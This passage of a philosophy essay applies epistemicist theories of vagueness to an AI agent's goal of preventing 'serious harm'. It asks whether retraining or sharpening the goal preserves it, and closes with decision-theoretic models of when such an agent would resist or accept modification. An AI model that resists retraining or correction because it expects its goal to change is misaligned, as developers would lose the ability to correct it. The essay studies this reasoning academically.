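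One obstacle is that nobody knows the overall pattern of use. Kerr and Scharp answer that companies are already recording a large part of it. An AI has its greatest advantage over a person here. Williamson holds that what even a single speaker means by "thin" depends on everything that speaker does with the word, and that speakers cannot survey it all. An agent that can run copies of itself could show ten thousand of them harms of every grade from 40 to 60, described in different words and contexts, and record the answers. The answers would not cover every disposition that might matter, but they would cover far more than any person can survey.

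Another source of ignorance is that the pattern of use could easily have been slightly different. Kerr and Scharp reply that slight differences don't change what words mean. According to the linguists they rely on, the evidence for theories of meaning is fairly narrow, chiefly speakers' judgements about which sentences follow from, contradict or mean the same as others. For the meaning to change, we would have to imagine people who accept "Heather broke the window" but might not accept "the window broke". Williamson also says that use includes many mistakes and that nobody can separate them all from correct use. Kerr and Scharp similarly reply that people who mistake some windows for doors still accept the right inferences.

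These replies seem to prove too little. Two speakers whose boundaries for "serious" are 53 and 54 can agree about every inference. Both will say that anything worse than a serious harm is serious, and that no serious harm is trivial. If only inferences count as evidence, there is no reason to prefer 53 to 54, and it is hard to see what makes either correct. Kerr and Scharp also count "patterns of classification", which could bear on the boundary. But then it matters how people classify borderline cases, where a small change in use is most likely to make a difference and errors are hardest to detect.

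The remaining source of ignorance is that nobody knows how use determines meaning. Williamson denies that any algorithm leads from use to meaning, and adds that someone who knew the whole pattern of use would still not know how it fixed the content. Kerr and Scharp reply that linguists already have theories that assign meanings on the basis of evidence about use. They consider the objection that such theories reveal the logical form of sentences but not the exact extensions of words, and answer that the theories do assign determinate extensions. However, a theory can imply that "serious" applies to harms above some threshold without specifying the threshold, which an agent needs to know to locate its boundary.

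Even complete results from the agent's experiment on its copies would not be enough to locate the boundary. Suppose the share of copies that call a harm serious rises evenly, from none at grade 40 to all of them at grade 60. The obvious rule, that a harm is serious when more than half of the copies say so, puts the boundary at 50. A rule that required all of them would put it at 60. Williamson rejects both majority and unanimous assent as the line between truth and falsehood. The boundary is in fact at 53, so the correct threshold is 65 per cent, but the agent has no more reason to choose 65 than 64, which would put the boundary at 52.8.

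Reading the weights would not obviously help, since the agent would learn why its copies answer as they do, and it already knows what they answer. The rule might also have to be more complicated than a percentage, if some answers count for more than others or some are mistakes by the agent's own standards. To identify the mistakes, the agent would already need to know where its value stops applying.

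If the agent had the correct rule, it would have the kind of method that Williamson's principle allows, because its answer would change whenever its use changed. The agent is now ignorant of the rule instead of the pattern. Its ignorance may also be narrower, since it might be able to rule out 41 and 59 as absurd readings of the graph.

Kerr and Scharp try to show that such a method is possible by imagining an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. A user points a phone at a wall and asks whether it is mauve, and the app replies that it is lavender. They suggest that the app might use algorithms that process language, classify examples, or construct scientific theories from data. Their closest real example is plant identification. Suppose a plant counts as an orchid, but nobody knows this because nobody knows all the relevant patterns in how the word "orchid" is used. If an algorithm trained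 on experts' classifications then predicts that the plant is an orchid, on their view "orchid" has become less vague.

The difficulty is in checking the answer. We may learn something about new photographs from an algorithm that is 95 per cent accurate at finding cats, but we know its accuracy because we can verify what is in some photographs. Nobody can verify which borderline harms are serious. Kerr and Scharp say that if a botanist had wrongly classified an orchid, the algorithm trained on that classification would have been wrong too, so they accept that the correct answer can differ from what the experts say. Where the experts have nothing to go on, an algorithm that has learned from them will still draw a line, and nobody can tell whether the line is in the right place.

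Kerr and Scharp call the optimistic view technological epistemicism. It accepts that boundaries are sharp and that vagueness is ignorance, but not that the ignorance is permanent. They don't commit to this view. They think it most plausible that some vagueness is ignorance, some comes from gaps in meaning and some from the world, in which case technology could only remove the first kind. They also put the burden on epistemicists to prove that science could never locate the boundaries. That is fair, since Williamson asserts that there is no algorithm and offers little argument for it, but an agent still has no method for locating its own boundary.

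### Minds greater than ours

In *Vagueness*, Williamson leaves open whether some being could know the boundaries. He says an epistemicist has no special reason to assert or deny that a being with cognitive powers beyond anything we can imagine could know whether a borderline person is thin. A case that is borderline for us need not be borderline for such a being, and he considers the abilities of creatures outside the speech community irrelevant.

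An AI agent that learned its words from us is not clearly outside our speech community. If it takes part in the practice of calling harms serious, it is one of the speakers whose ignorance Williamson set out to explain. But it might be unusually good at telling meanings apart. Williamson says the alternative meanings that block knowledge are ones native speakers cannot distinguish from the actual meaning. An agent that could distinguish more of these from the actual meaning would have a smaller margin for error, and fewer harms would be borderline for it.

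Philosophers have also considered an omniscient being, usually to test epistemicism's rivals, which say there is no boundary to know. Paganini (2010), in *God's silence*, describes a line of women whose heights fall by tiny steps from two metres to one. An omniscient being goes along the line and answers "Is this woman tall?" for each. On her account, Williamson argued that if several such beings were cooperative and used any discretion conservatively, they would all stop saying yes at the same woman. There would then be a boundary after all, and any omniscient being would know it.

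In *Vagueness and the mind of God* (2005), Hawthorne replies on behalf of supervaluationism, the main rival view. According to Paganini, Hawthorne holds that a cooperative God would say yes if and only if the woman was tall. Since "tall" has no exact boundary on this view, God's behaviour would have none either. The answers would begin as clear yeses and change gradually, with no exact point at which God stopped saying yes.

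Paganini finds this unconvincing. If Annie is a borderline case and God knows it, the most helpful answer is that it is indeterminate whether she is tall, which is quite different from a half-hearted yes. But God could not give that kind of answer for every woman. Some women must have a status that no description truly captures, or the descriptions would divide the line of women at exact points. Nothing God could say about these women would be cooperative, so Paganini concludes that an omniscient being can't serve as a test of these theories.

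Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, notes that we don't want to say yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and he finds it natural to think that someone who knew all the relevant facts wouldn't want to either. On this view, a more capable agent would be no closer to finding its boundary, because the agent's hesitation doesn't come from missing information.

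For an epistemicist, the boundary's location is a fact, so an omniscient being knows it by definition. An agent with great but limited powers has to find it out, and might become confident that its value begins at 53, perhaps because part of its system output that number. Kerr and Scharp expect people to reject an algorithm's ruling on the meaning of "mauve" unless it comes with an explanation they can understand, and the agent should demand at least as much from a report about its own goal. The explanation would have to show why the facts about its training and conduct put the boundary at 53 and not at 52.8. Without one, the agent could still adopt 53 as its line from then on, but it would be making a decision about its goal, like a speaker who announces that "child" will mean anyone under eighteen.

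## Whether every modification changes or preserves the goal

An agent modifies itself when it adopts 53 as its line, and developers modify it when they retrain it on new examples of serious harm. The agent's reason to resist a modification depends on whether it changes the agent's goal. Epistemicism implies that there is always a fact about this, because the old and new goals each have an exact boundary. Whether anyone can know that fact is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how alike two goals must be to count as the same.

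### What follows from excluded middle

According to the law of excluded middle, a principle of classical logic, every statement of the form "A or not A" is true. Let $P$ stand for "this modification preserves the goal", and let "changes" mean simply "does not preserve". Then

$$P \vee \neg P$$

is true of every modification, from a tiny adjustment of the agent's weights to a complete rewrite.

It is easy to mistake this for a stronger claim, that every modification definitely preserves the goal or definitely changes it. With $\Delta$ for "definitely", the stronger claim is

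$$\Delta P \vee \Delta \neg P.$$

For an epistemicist, a truth is definite when vagueness does not hide it. The claim that every modification either definitely changes or definitely preserves the goal is therefore about what we are in a position to know. It doesn't follow from the weaker claim that every modification either changes or preserves the goal, just as "the coin under the cup shows heads or tails" doesn't entail that somebody can tell which. Williamson accepts the step from $\Delta P$ (definitely $P$) to $P$, since whatever is definitely so is so, but the reverse step fails whenever vagueness hides a truth.

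A small model illustrates the failure. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* adopts a framework from Williamson in which each point of a model is one sharp interpretation of the language. A statement is definitely true if it is true on the correct interpretation and on every other interpretation that could easily have been correct without our noticing. Suppose the agent's value used to begin at 53 but could easily have begun anywhere from 40 to 60. Developers then give the agent a fixed rule, so that its value begins at exactly 55. Suppose also that a modification preserves a goal only if its boundary does not move at all.

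| Where an interpretation puts the old boundary | $P$ | $\neg P$ | $P \vee \neg P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | False | True | True |
| 53 (the correct one) | False | True | True |
| 55 | True | False | True |

$P \vee \neg P$ is definitely true because it is true on every interpretation. But $P$ is false on some interpretations and $\neg P$ is false on another, so neither is definitely true. The modification changes the goal, but it does not definitely change it. Sharpening the goal to 75 would definitely change it, because no nearby interpretation puts the old boundary there.

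Williamson also points out that "and", "or" and "not" cannot make a borderline statement out of statements that aren't borderline. So if vagueness keeps the agent from knowing whether a modification preserves the goal, that vagueness must come from something the statement is about. In the example, it comes only from the old boundary, because the new one is exactly 55. Ordinary retraining produces a new goal as vague as the old one, so the agent can know neither boundary.

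The word "definitely" is vague too. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* argues that whether something is definitely true depends on which interpretations are similar enough to the correct one, and "similar enough" has no clear limit. Some modifications will therefore definitely change the goal, although nobody can know that they definitely change it.

### Exactly the same boundary

By the strictest standard, two goals are the same only if they have exactly the same boundary. This fits the idea that a goal is the content that sorts outcomes into better and worse, since goals that sort even one outcome differently have different contents. Everitt and his colleagues also use this standard in their formal model.

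Semantic plasticity makes this standard very hard to meet, since even light retraining may move the boundary. Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Semantic Plasticity*, a set of slides for a talk, give a mathematical argument for why exact sameness should be so rare. They take the claim that Nottingham is pretty far from Oxford, together with every variant that is stricter or looser by up to a kilometre. There are uncountably many variants, as many as there are points on a line. They then ask in what share of physically possible worlds somebody asserts exactly a given variant, and they make two assumptions:

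1. Either every variant gets a share above zero or none does, because no variant is special.
2. In any one world, people assert only finitely many of the variants.

Uncountably many shares above zero cannot fit into a finite total unless some worlds count towards infinitely many of them. The second assumption rules that out, so every variant gets a share of zero.

The argument carries over if we replace the variants with the possible boundaries of an agent's value, and the worlds with the ways its retraining might have gone. The agent ends up with one boundary each time, so the second assumption holds. If no boundary is special, there is zero chance that retraining ends on any boundary named in advance, including 53.

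The first assumption is the weak point in this application. Retraining starts from the old agent, and some modifications may not change anything that determines the boundary. A change that only speeds up the agent's arithmetic probably doesn't. The argument is more convincing for training that alters how the agent treats harms, though even there someone could deny that every boundary is equally available.

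Dorr and Hawthorne describe what they call the Patchwork model, on which a word can keep its meaning through small changes in use. The model divides possible patterns of use into cells, and every pattern in a cell gives the word the same meaning. Most light retraining would then leave the agent in its cell, with its goal unchanged. Dorr and Hawthorne ask why some meanings should get a cell when others very close to them do not, and why the edges of the cells should lie where they do. They also point out that some speakers must be near an edge. The slightest retraining would give an agent in that position a new goal without warning. The Patchwork model therefore makes changes of goal rarer, but an agent still couldn't tell which modifications cause them.

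Even an exact match would be impossible to recognise. Williamson's example is "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same shrub. Someone can learn either word without the other, and no rule ties them together. Even if both words happen to apply to exactly the same plants, back to the first ones that evolved, speakers could easily have applied one word slightly more widely than the other, so it is not definite that all and only furze is gorse. Likewise, the agent's values before and after retraining might both begin at 53, and nobody would be able to know it.

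An unmodified copy of the agent is an exception, because it definitely has the same goal. The same facts fix the goal's boundary for the original and the copy, so if those facts had been different, both boundaries would have moved together. No interpretation therefore gives the two agents different goals.

If exact sameness is the right standard, the goal-preservation argument covers nearly all retraining that affects how an agent treats harms, including retraining that moves the boundary from 53 to 53.0001. That seems absurd, though it may seem so partly because it supposes that the agent would mind so small a change.

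### A boundary close enough

A more forgiving standard counts two goals as the same if their boundaries are close enough. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, gives the example of the metre. Since 1798 scientists have fixed its length at least six times, with different devices, to make the unit more stable and useful. Some of the adjustments were tiny, but each changed which lengths count as a metre. Haslanger thinks we can still say that the concept of a metre survived these changes in its content. She adds that whether there was one concept all along depends on what we are asking about it.

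If closeness is the standard, however, small changes that each preserve the goal can add up to a large one. Suppose moving the boundary by up to 5 points preserves the goal, and developers retrain the agent ten times, moving the boundary up 4 points each time. Every round preserves the goal, but the boundary has gone from 53 to 93, and the agent now ignores nearly everything it used to prevent. This is the heap paradox applied to goals. Dorr and Hawthorne notice the same problem with "equally funny". If one joke is exactly as funny as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is as funny as the third, so we can't count jokes as equally funny whenever the difference between them is minute. "Same goal" seems to work the same way.

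Developers can stop the drift by comparing each version with the first one instead of with its predecessor. But if the first version is at 53, versions at 49 and 57 both preserve its goal, because each is 4 points away, even though they are 8 points from each other. Two versions could then both preserve the original goal without having the same goal as each other.

Dorr and Hawthorne consider a subtler remedy, in which context settles part of the vagueness. Two obviously similar things count as the same while we are comparing them, and the line may fall elsewhere in another conversation. Applied to goals, this would let a developer comparing two neighbouring versions correctly say that their goals are the same, and an auditor comparing the first version with the tenth correctly say that theirs are different. But two people who say "it has the same goal" on different occasions may then be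 making different claims. The developers of a long series of versions would have to combine such reports, and could reach a false conclusion even if every report were true.

Nobody has set 5 points as the limit for a new boundary to count as "close enough" to the old one. An epistemicist has to say that "close enough", like "serious", has a hidden cut-off, which might be 5 or 4.9. So a modification can preserve the goal without definitely preserving it, either because nobody knows where the old boundary was or because nobody knows how far a boundary may move.

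Requiring closeness rather than exact sameness still has an advantage, because some retraining then definitely preserves the goal. We can know that two friends differ in height by about a centimetre without knowing how tall either is. Similarly, developers might know that light training moved the agent's boundary by at most a tenth of a point without knowing where it was before or is now. They would need to assume that small changes in use cause only small shifts in meaning. If they are right, the change falls well within any reasonable standard of closeness.

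Haslanger suggests, more radically, that a concept might stay the same when its content changes, because it keeps its function. She imagines drinkable water becoming so scarce that the word "water" comes to cover only the drinkable kind. If serving our practical needs matters more to the concept's identity than its exact content does, we could call it the same concept. This is less plausible for goals. If an agent's goal of preventing serious harm stays the same as long as it serves some further purpose, then that purpose looks like the agent's real goal, and preventing serious harm looks like a means to it.

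### The same switching point

To get an answer they can check, developers could show the agent harms of every grade before and after a modification and record the grade at which it starts to intervene. If this switching point is 50 both times, the goal is the same by this standard.

This test gives wrong results in both directions. In the earlier example, where cheaper resources moved the agent's switching point from 50 to 45, the test would indicate a change of goal when only the cost of acting had changed. If retraining instead moved the value boundary from 53 to 56 but left the agent's credences and costs alone, the agent would still intervene above 50, and the test would miss the change of goal.

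An agent that kept the same switching point no matter what would be preserving a habit rather than a goal. Developers who care mainly about what the agent does may still find it useful to compare switching points, but the goal-preservation argument is about what the agent wants.

### Refining a goal

According to epistemicism, a vague goal already has an exact boundary, so it has no gaps to fill. A sharpening makes the agent apply its value with one exact cut-off, which must either match the existing boundary or replace it with another. Sharpening can therefore change the goal, though people often speak as if it left the goal intact and only filled in gaps.

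Suppose that harms come only in whole-number grades and that the boundary is equally likely to be any of the twenty numbers from 41 to 60. Whichever of these numbers the developers choose when they try to clarify the goal, they have a 19 in 20 chance of giving the agent a different one. If severity varies smoothly, as in the original example, their chance of preserving the goal is zero.

A sharpening is more likely to preserve the goal if the new line only has to be close to the old boundary. Suppose again that severity varies smoothly, that the agent's credence about the old boundary is spread evenly from 40 to 60, and that a new line preserves the goal if it lies within 5 points of that boundary. Sharpening to 50 then preserves the goal if the old boundary was between 45 and 55. That is half the range, so the agent's credence that the goal is preserved is one half.

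| New line | Distance from 53 | Does it preserve the goal? | Agent's credence that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 11 | No | 0.35 |
| 45 | 8 | No | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 53 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 57 | 4 | Yes | 0.4 |

The agent has the same credence that it would preserve its goal with any line from 45 to 55, so it is no more confident in the true boundary than in 45, which changes its goal. The matter would be definite only if a goal could survive a larger shift in its boundary. If a boundary could move by 10 points without changing the goal, a sharpening to 50 would definitely preserve the goal, since every possible old boundary is within 10 points of 50.

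Epistemicists can reply that in another kind of refinement, the agent corrects its beliefs about a boundary that stays where it is. Haslanger makes the same distinction for concepts in general. A dog owner and a vet share the concept of a dog, which covers the same animals for both, but the vet has a much finer grasp of it. Haslanger calls improving our grasp in this way epistemic amelioration, and she separates it from semantic amelioration, which changes the content. She warns that a change of content can go unnoticed when people keep the old word.

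In the epistemic sense of refinement, the agent learns more about where the boundary lies. Suppose it studies how people talk about injuries, rules out the ends of its range, and concludes that the boundary is between 45 and 58. If its credence is spread evenly over this narrower range and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it now intervenes at grades above 51.5 instead of 50. Its goal has not changed, and by the standard of that goal its behaviour has probably improved. But if the boundary is unknowable, refinement cannot narrow the range to a single number, so an agent that picks one is no longer refining.

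It can be hard to tell whether a case is a correction or a replacement. Haslanger imagines discovering that a breed everyone calls a dog does not belong to the dog species. If "dog" stood for the species all along, people had a false belief about the breed and have corrected it. If universal usage had made "dog" cover the breed, people who stop applying the word to it have given the word a new content. The word "dog" at least has a species it could have stood for. Nothing comparable marks off serious harms, so there is less reason to think that an agent that changes its verdicts about them is discovering what it always wanted.

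If an agent's verdicts about which harms are serious help to fix the boundary of its value, retraining that corrects many of those verdicts may also move the boundary. This is less of a problem for an agent whose goal uses the public meaning of "serious". One agent's change of mind hardly affects how millions of people use the word, so the boundary stays almost where it was while the agent's beliefs about it improve. An agent whose own verdicts help to fix the boundary can still learn about it, but can't easily tell whether retraining has corrected its beliefs about the boundary or moved the boundary itself.

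### Why the modified agent may notice nothing

Suppose that retraining moves the boundary of an agent's own value from 53 to 56, and that its meaning of "serious" moves too. Before the change, the agent says that it aims to prevent serious harm. This is true, because its aim and its word "serious" both cover harms from grade 53 up. After the change, the same sentence is still true, because both now cover harms from 56 up. The agent gives the same answers about a broken neck and a paper cut. It also remains unsure about a harm of grade 54, although that harm was serious in its old sense of the word and is not in its new one. If the old version could question the new one, each would think the other's description matched its own goal.

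If the agent's word had kept its public meaning, the agent's statement about its goal would now be slightly false. The agent would still have no way to notice the error, because it doesn't know where the public boundary is either.

PhilPapers' *Externalism and slow switching* summarises a larger change of this kind, in which Oscar unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth, where everything looks the same but the liquid in the lakes is not H2O. At first his word "water" still stands for H2O. Many philosophers who think our surroundings help fix what we mean hold that it gradually comes to stand for the local liquid, without Oscar noticing. A chemist could tell Oscar what had happened, but nobody could tell the agent, because no test separates a boundary at 53 from one at 56.

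Philosophers also disagree about what Oscar ends up with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the usual interpretation is that he loses his old concept and gets a new one, but some philosophers think he keeps both and can't tell them apart. Similarly, an agent could end up with two values, one that begins at 53 and another at 56, each at work in different situations. The modification would then have preserved one goal and added another, so asking whether it preserved the agent's goal would be the wrong question.

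The agent's statements about its past goals may be false even when its statements about its present goals are true. Dorr and Hawthorne begin with an ordinary report, "Five minutes ago, Sally said that salad was delicious." If the meaning of the sentence has shifted even slightly since then, the speaker attributes to Sally something she did not quite say. The retrained agent that says "last month I aimed to prevent serious harm" would be making the same mistake, because it attributes to its earlier self a goal that begins at 56, whereas the earlier goal began at 53. So "I have always aimed to prevent serious harm" is false, even though "I aim to prevent serious harm" is true and the agent has forgotten nothing.

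If plasticity made nearly every such report false, that would be a reason to doubt plasticity. *Semantic Plasticity and Speech Reports* (2014) raises this problem for reports about what someone would have said, which seem to require a very finely tuned coincidence to be true. Dorr and Hawthorne respond with a view they call Multiplicity, on which a speaker who sincerely says one sentence almost always asserts a vast number of slightly different things. *Propositional Profusion and Semantic Plasticity* (Dorr 2011) makes a similar claim about ordinary relations to propositions, including belief and knowledge. When people say the same sentence months apart, they rarely assert exactly the same things, but what they assert often overlaps a great deal.

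If wanting is like asserting, the agent wanted many slightly different things at once. It wanted to prevent harms from 52.9 up, from 53 up, from 53.1 up, and so on through a narrow band. After light retraining the band has moved a little, and the agent can truly say that it still wants something it wanted before. But its goals are rarely exactly the same, because the two bands hardly ever coincide. How much they must overlap for the goal to count as preserved is as vague as how close the old and new boundaries must be. This account also replaces the one hidden boundary with many, and an epistemicist might wonder whether the agent's goal is still as exact as the theory requires.

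### The supervaluationist verdict

For a supervaluationist, the acceptable boundaries of "serious" might be all those from 40 to 60. If preserving a goal requires exact sameness, the sharpening to 50 preserves the goal on the boundary at 50 and changes it on every other acceptable boundary. The statement "this modification preserves the goal" is therefore neither true nor false, but "this modification preserves the goal or changes it" is true, because it holds on every acceptable boundary. The supervaluationist and the epistemicist both accept $P \vee \neg P$ and reject $\Delta P \vee \Delta\neg P$, but only the epistemicist thinks there is an unknown fact about whether the modification preserves the goal.

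Epistemicists and supervaluationists also block the inference in different places. An epistemicist says that a modification can preserve the goal without definitely preserving it. A supervaluationist who equates truth with truth on every acceptable boundary can't say this so easily, because on that view whatever is true is definitely true. As Domosławski explains, $\Delta P \vee \Delta\neg P$ (definitely $P$ or definitely not $P$) follows from $P$, and it also follows from $\neg P$. Normally, whatever follows from each of two alternatives follows from the claim that one of them holds. The supervaluationist has to restrict this rule, called proof by cases, to avoid concluding that there are no borderline cases. Supervaluationists answer that mathematicians don't need the unrestricted rule because their terms are precise, but that answer doesn't help an agent reasoning about a vague goal.

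The supervaluationist can give a friendlier account of refinement. Sharpening the boundary to 50 keeps every harm that was definitely serious inside the goal and every harm that definitely wasn't outside it. It settles only cases that the old goal had left open, so the agent has lost no fact. The new goal definitely begins at 50 and the old one did not definitely begin there, but it doesn't follow that they are different goals. Similarly, before the police solve a case, it may be definite that the butler is the butler and not definite that the thief is the butler, but it doesn't follow that the thief is someone else. If the old goal's boundary is drawn at 50, which is one acceptable place to draw it, the old goal and the new one are the same.

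Supervaluationism has some appeal for anyone who thinks that developers can clarify a goal without replacing it, because it treats some sharpenings as filling a gap in the goal. The familiar difficulty is saying which boundaries are acceptable, since setting the boundary at 40 would count as filling a gap and setting it at 39.9 would count as changing the goal.

### Goals with no line at all

Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that an epistemicist does not have to accept sharp boundaries. Like Williamson, Watson holds that every borderline statement is either true or false and that nobody can know which. But a serious harm can be very close to one that isn't serious without a single point separating all the serious harms from all the others, because the two kinds might be mixed together.

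Watson compares this to wallpaper that fades from black on the left to white on the right, printed entirely in black and white dots too small to see. The black part has no edge, and if the dots are infinitely small, no magnifying glass will reveal one. Someone who throws a dart at the middle of the wall will hit black or white but cannot know beforehand which. Watson thinks borderline cases are like the dots in the grey part, because meaning depends on use and people use vague words erratically in borderline cases. Epistemicists usually expect use to produce an orderly line, but Watson thinks a disorderly scatter is the more natural result.

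If an agent's value were scattered like this, no sharpening could ever hit it. A rule with a single cut-off differs from a scatter wherever the cut-off falls, so by the exact standard every sharpening definitely changes the goal. The question is then how much it changes. Suppose that the share of serious harms rises evenly from none at grade 40 to all at grade 60. A cut-off at $c$ then misclassifies harms amounting to

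$$\frac{(c-40)^2 + (60-c)^2}{40}$$

points of the scale. The figure is lowest at 50, where it is 5 points, a quarter of the borderline range. With a single hidden boundary at 53, the same sharpening would misclassify only the 3 points between 50 and 53. An agent that didn't know where the boundary was would expect to misclassify 5 points on average, the same amount that Watson's scatter would guarantee. The two versions of epistemicism would therefore give the agent much the same expectations about a sharpening, and they differ over whether it has any chance of getting the goal exactly right.

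The scatter is harder to believe in for severity than for baldness. Baldness depends on the arrangement of the hair as well as the number of hairs, so a man with more hair may be bald when a man with less is not. The agent's grade of severity already takes everything relevant into account. With a scattered value, the agent would prevent a harm of grade 50.01 and ignore a slightly worse one of grade 50.02, but most people would say that anything worse than a serious harm is serious. Watson can preserve this principle only for clear cases, so that whatever is worse than a definitely serious harm is definitely serious.

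Watson's account of what makes a borderline statement true also needs defending. On this account, an imagined jury of ideally competent speakers considers each use of a vague word. The statement is false if they all agree that it is false, and true otherwise. This reverses Williamson's default. The sprained wrist that did not count as "serious" on his account would count as serious unless every juror agreed that it was not, and an agent with the goal of preventing serious harm would then have to attend to it.

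The model also depends on a scale with no smallest step. If severity comes in tenths of a grade, there are 200 steps between 40 and 60, and at least one of them must separate a harm that isn't serious from one that is. A scatter would contain many such steps, so it would add sharp lines instead of removing them. Watson answers that units of measurement only approximate quantities that vary smoothly. This is reasonable for injuries, but an agent that represents severity in tenths may have a goal that distinguishes them no more finely than that.

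## How an agent weighs a modification it cannot classify

An agent that can't tell whether a modification would change its goal still has to accept or resist the modification. Under epistemicism, this looks like an ordinary decision under uncertainty, which decision theory already covers, because every modification either changes the goal or preserves it and the agent just doesn't know which.

### Vagueness as ordinary uncertainty

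Williams develops this idea for moral decisions. Suppose you said something at a party about voting for Mary as party president, and you have since learned that her rival Fred has much better policies. If you can't remember whether you promised, you are uncertain about an ordinary fact. But suppose you remember every word, and the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. You still don't know whether you promised.

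For the epistemicist, there is a fact about whether you promised, both when you have forgotten what you said and when you remember your words but they were a borderline promise. Vagueness is one more source of ignorance, like a bad memory or an unreliable witness. Williams sees no reason why the source should matter, so whatever advice we give to people who have forgotten, we should also give to people whose words were a borderline promise. The two situations seem to call for different attitudes because, if there were no fact about the borderline case, someone who remembered everything would have nothing to find out or hope for, while someone who had forgotten could still look for witnesses and hope they hadn't promised.

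The usual advice is to maximise expected value. An agent following it would work out how well the modified agent would serve its goal under each possible boundary, then average the results, weighted by its credence in each boundary. It could then decide whether to resist without settling whether the modification changes its goal.

### Uncertainty about facts or about values

Williams points out that this procedure depends on what kind of uncertainty vagueness produces. Someone who doesn't know what a button will do is uncertain about facts, and should average over the possible results. Someone else may know exactly what life in a perfect virtual-reality simulation would be like, but not whether such a life is good. That person is uncertain about values. Williams thinks uncertainty about values should not affect what a person ought to do. On his view, we average over the possible facts but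 use the correct values, even if we don't know what they are.

His main example uses a rule that gives an outcome the value 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the feature is that nobody suffers a serious harm, and one action is certain to produce an outcome whose worst harm has grade 50. The agent has credence 0.5 that this harm is serious. An alternative action has an expected value of 0.8.

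If the agent's uncertainty is about facts, the grade-50 outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and the agent should choose the alternative. If its uncertainty is about values, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0. With the boundary at 53, a harm of grade 50 isn't serious, so the outcome is worth 1 and the agent ought to bring it about, though it cannot know this.

Williams leans towards treating the uncertainty as factual, though he knows of no compelling argument on either side. One reason to call it uncertainty about values is that the agent may have a complete description of the outcome and still not know its value, because it doesn't know which of several exact value functions its rule picks out. One reason to call it factual is that the agent knows the rule and is unsure only how to apply it. We can also distinguish an outcome in which the grade-50 harm is serious from one in which it isn't.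 The agent then knows the value of each outcome but not which one its action will produce.

Williams thinks the uncertainty is factual when the vague word lies outside the moral rule. If you promised to install a water pipe safely, the word "safely" is in your promise but not in the rule against breaking promises, so your doubt about whether the pipe is safe is about whether you kept your word. An AI agent could be in the same position if its goal were to carry out its instructions and the vague word "serious" appeared only in the instructions.

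The factual treatment seems better for predicting what an agent will do. Williams links his view to the claim that moral ignorance doesn't excuse wrongdoing, but whether a machine is excused doesn't affect how it tries to get what it wants. The machine also can't follow the advice to use its correct values, because it can't find out where their boundary lies.

### What a new cut-off costs

Suppose the agent will meet harms spread evenly over grades 0 to 100, and intervening needlessly is as bad as missing a serious harm. Its best policy, as before, is to intervene above 50. Developers now propose a modification after which its successor will intervene above a cut-off $t$. The successor will misjudge harms that fall between $t$ and the true boundary. If $t$ is 60 and the boundary is 53, it will ignore seven serious harms in every 100 cases.

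The agent doesn't know the boundary, so it has to average over the possibilities. For a cut-off between 40 and 60, the expected number of misjudged cases per 100 comes from the formula for Watson's scattered value, which simplifies to

$$L(t) = 5 + \frac{(t-50)^2}{20}.$$

For a cut-off outside that range, it is simply the distance from $t$ to 50.

| Successor's cut-off | Credence that the goal changes | Expected misjudged cases per 100 | Actual misjudged cases, with the boundary at 53 |
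|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 52 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 53 | 1 | 5.45 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 80 | 1 | 30 | 27 |

The second column is based on the assumptions that the modification also sets the boundary of the successor's goal at the cut-off, and that a goal survives only if its boundary doesn't move at all. Severity varies smoothly here, so the agent is practically certain that each of these modifications changes its goal.

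The probability that a modification changes the goal is therefore almost useless for deciding whether to resist it. Compared with carrying on at 50, the expected loss rises from zero at a cut-off of 50 to 25 cases per 100 at a cut-off of 80. If a goal can survive a shift of up to 5 points, the agent's credence that the goal changes is 0.5 for every cut-off from 45 to 55, although the expected loss is 1.25 cases per 100 at 55 and zero at 50.

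The agent would rather have a successor at 50, which it is sure has a different goal, than gamble on a line that might be exactly right. Williams mentions well-known drug cases with the same structure. A doctor can prescribe a drug that will relieve a patient's illness, or one of two others that she can't tell apart, one of which will cure the patient completely while the other will kill. She should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best of the three.

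The agent has slightly more reason to resist a sharpening to 53, the one modification that would preserve its goal, than a sharpening to 50. It expects the move to 53 to add 0.45 misjudged cases per 100, when the move would actually prevent three. Its reasoning is not mistaken, because no evidence available to it favours 53.

These figures depend only on how the successor will act. If retraining moved the boundary of the agent's value from 53 to 56 but the agent still acted from 50, the expected loss would be zero, and this calculation would give the agent no reason to resist the change.

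Sharpening the boundary to 50 does leave the agent slightly worse off, however, because it can no longer adjust. If needless interventions became only a third as bad as missed harms, an agent unsure of its boundary would start intervening at 45, while a successor certain that its value begins at 50 would stay there. Counting a needless intervention as 1 and a missed serious harm as 3, the expected loss per 100 cases under the old goal would be 10 for the successor and 7.5 for the unmodified agent. Being unable to use later learning matters less. If study narrowed the boundary to between 45 and 58, the unmodified agent would move to 51.5 and misjudge about 0.17 fewer cases per 100.

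If vagueness is treated as uncertainty about values, the agent should compare cut-offs by their distance from the boundary, 53, and so accept a move from 50 to 52 but not to 60. The agent can't make this comparison because it doesn't know where the boundary is, but it can still judge large changes. A cut-off of 60 is worse than 50 only if the boundary is below 55, whereas any cut-off above 70 is worse than 50 wherever the boundary lies between 40 and 60. Both treatments therefore imply that the agent should object to a cut-off of 80. They differ over smaller changes, where treating vagueness as uncertainty about values gives the agent no advice it can use.

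### Where the agent gives way

Resisting a modification might take effort that the agent could spend on preventing harm, or lead the developers to replace the agent. It may also damage something else the agent cares about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that agents may have multiple final goals, including respect for human preferences, and that we can't predict what they will do to preserve themselves without knowing how much weight each goal has. Nor can we predict what they will do to preserve a particular goal. An agent that wants to prevent serious harm and also wants its developers to stay in charge has a standing reason to let them retrain it.

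Let $r$ be the cost of resisting, measured in misjudged cases per 100. The agent gives way when its expected extra loss is no greater than $r$. For cut-offs between 40 and 60 this means

$$\frac{(t-50)^2}{20} \le r.$$

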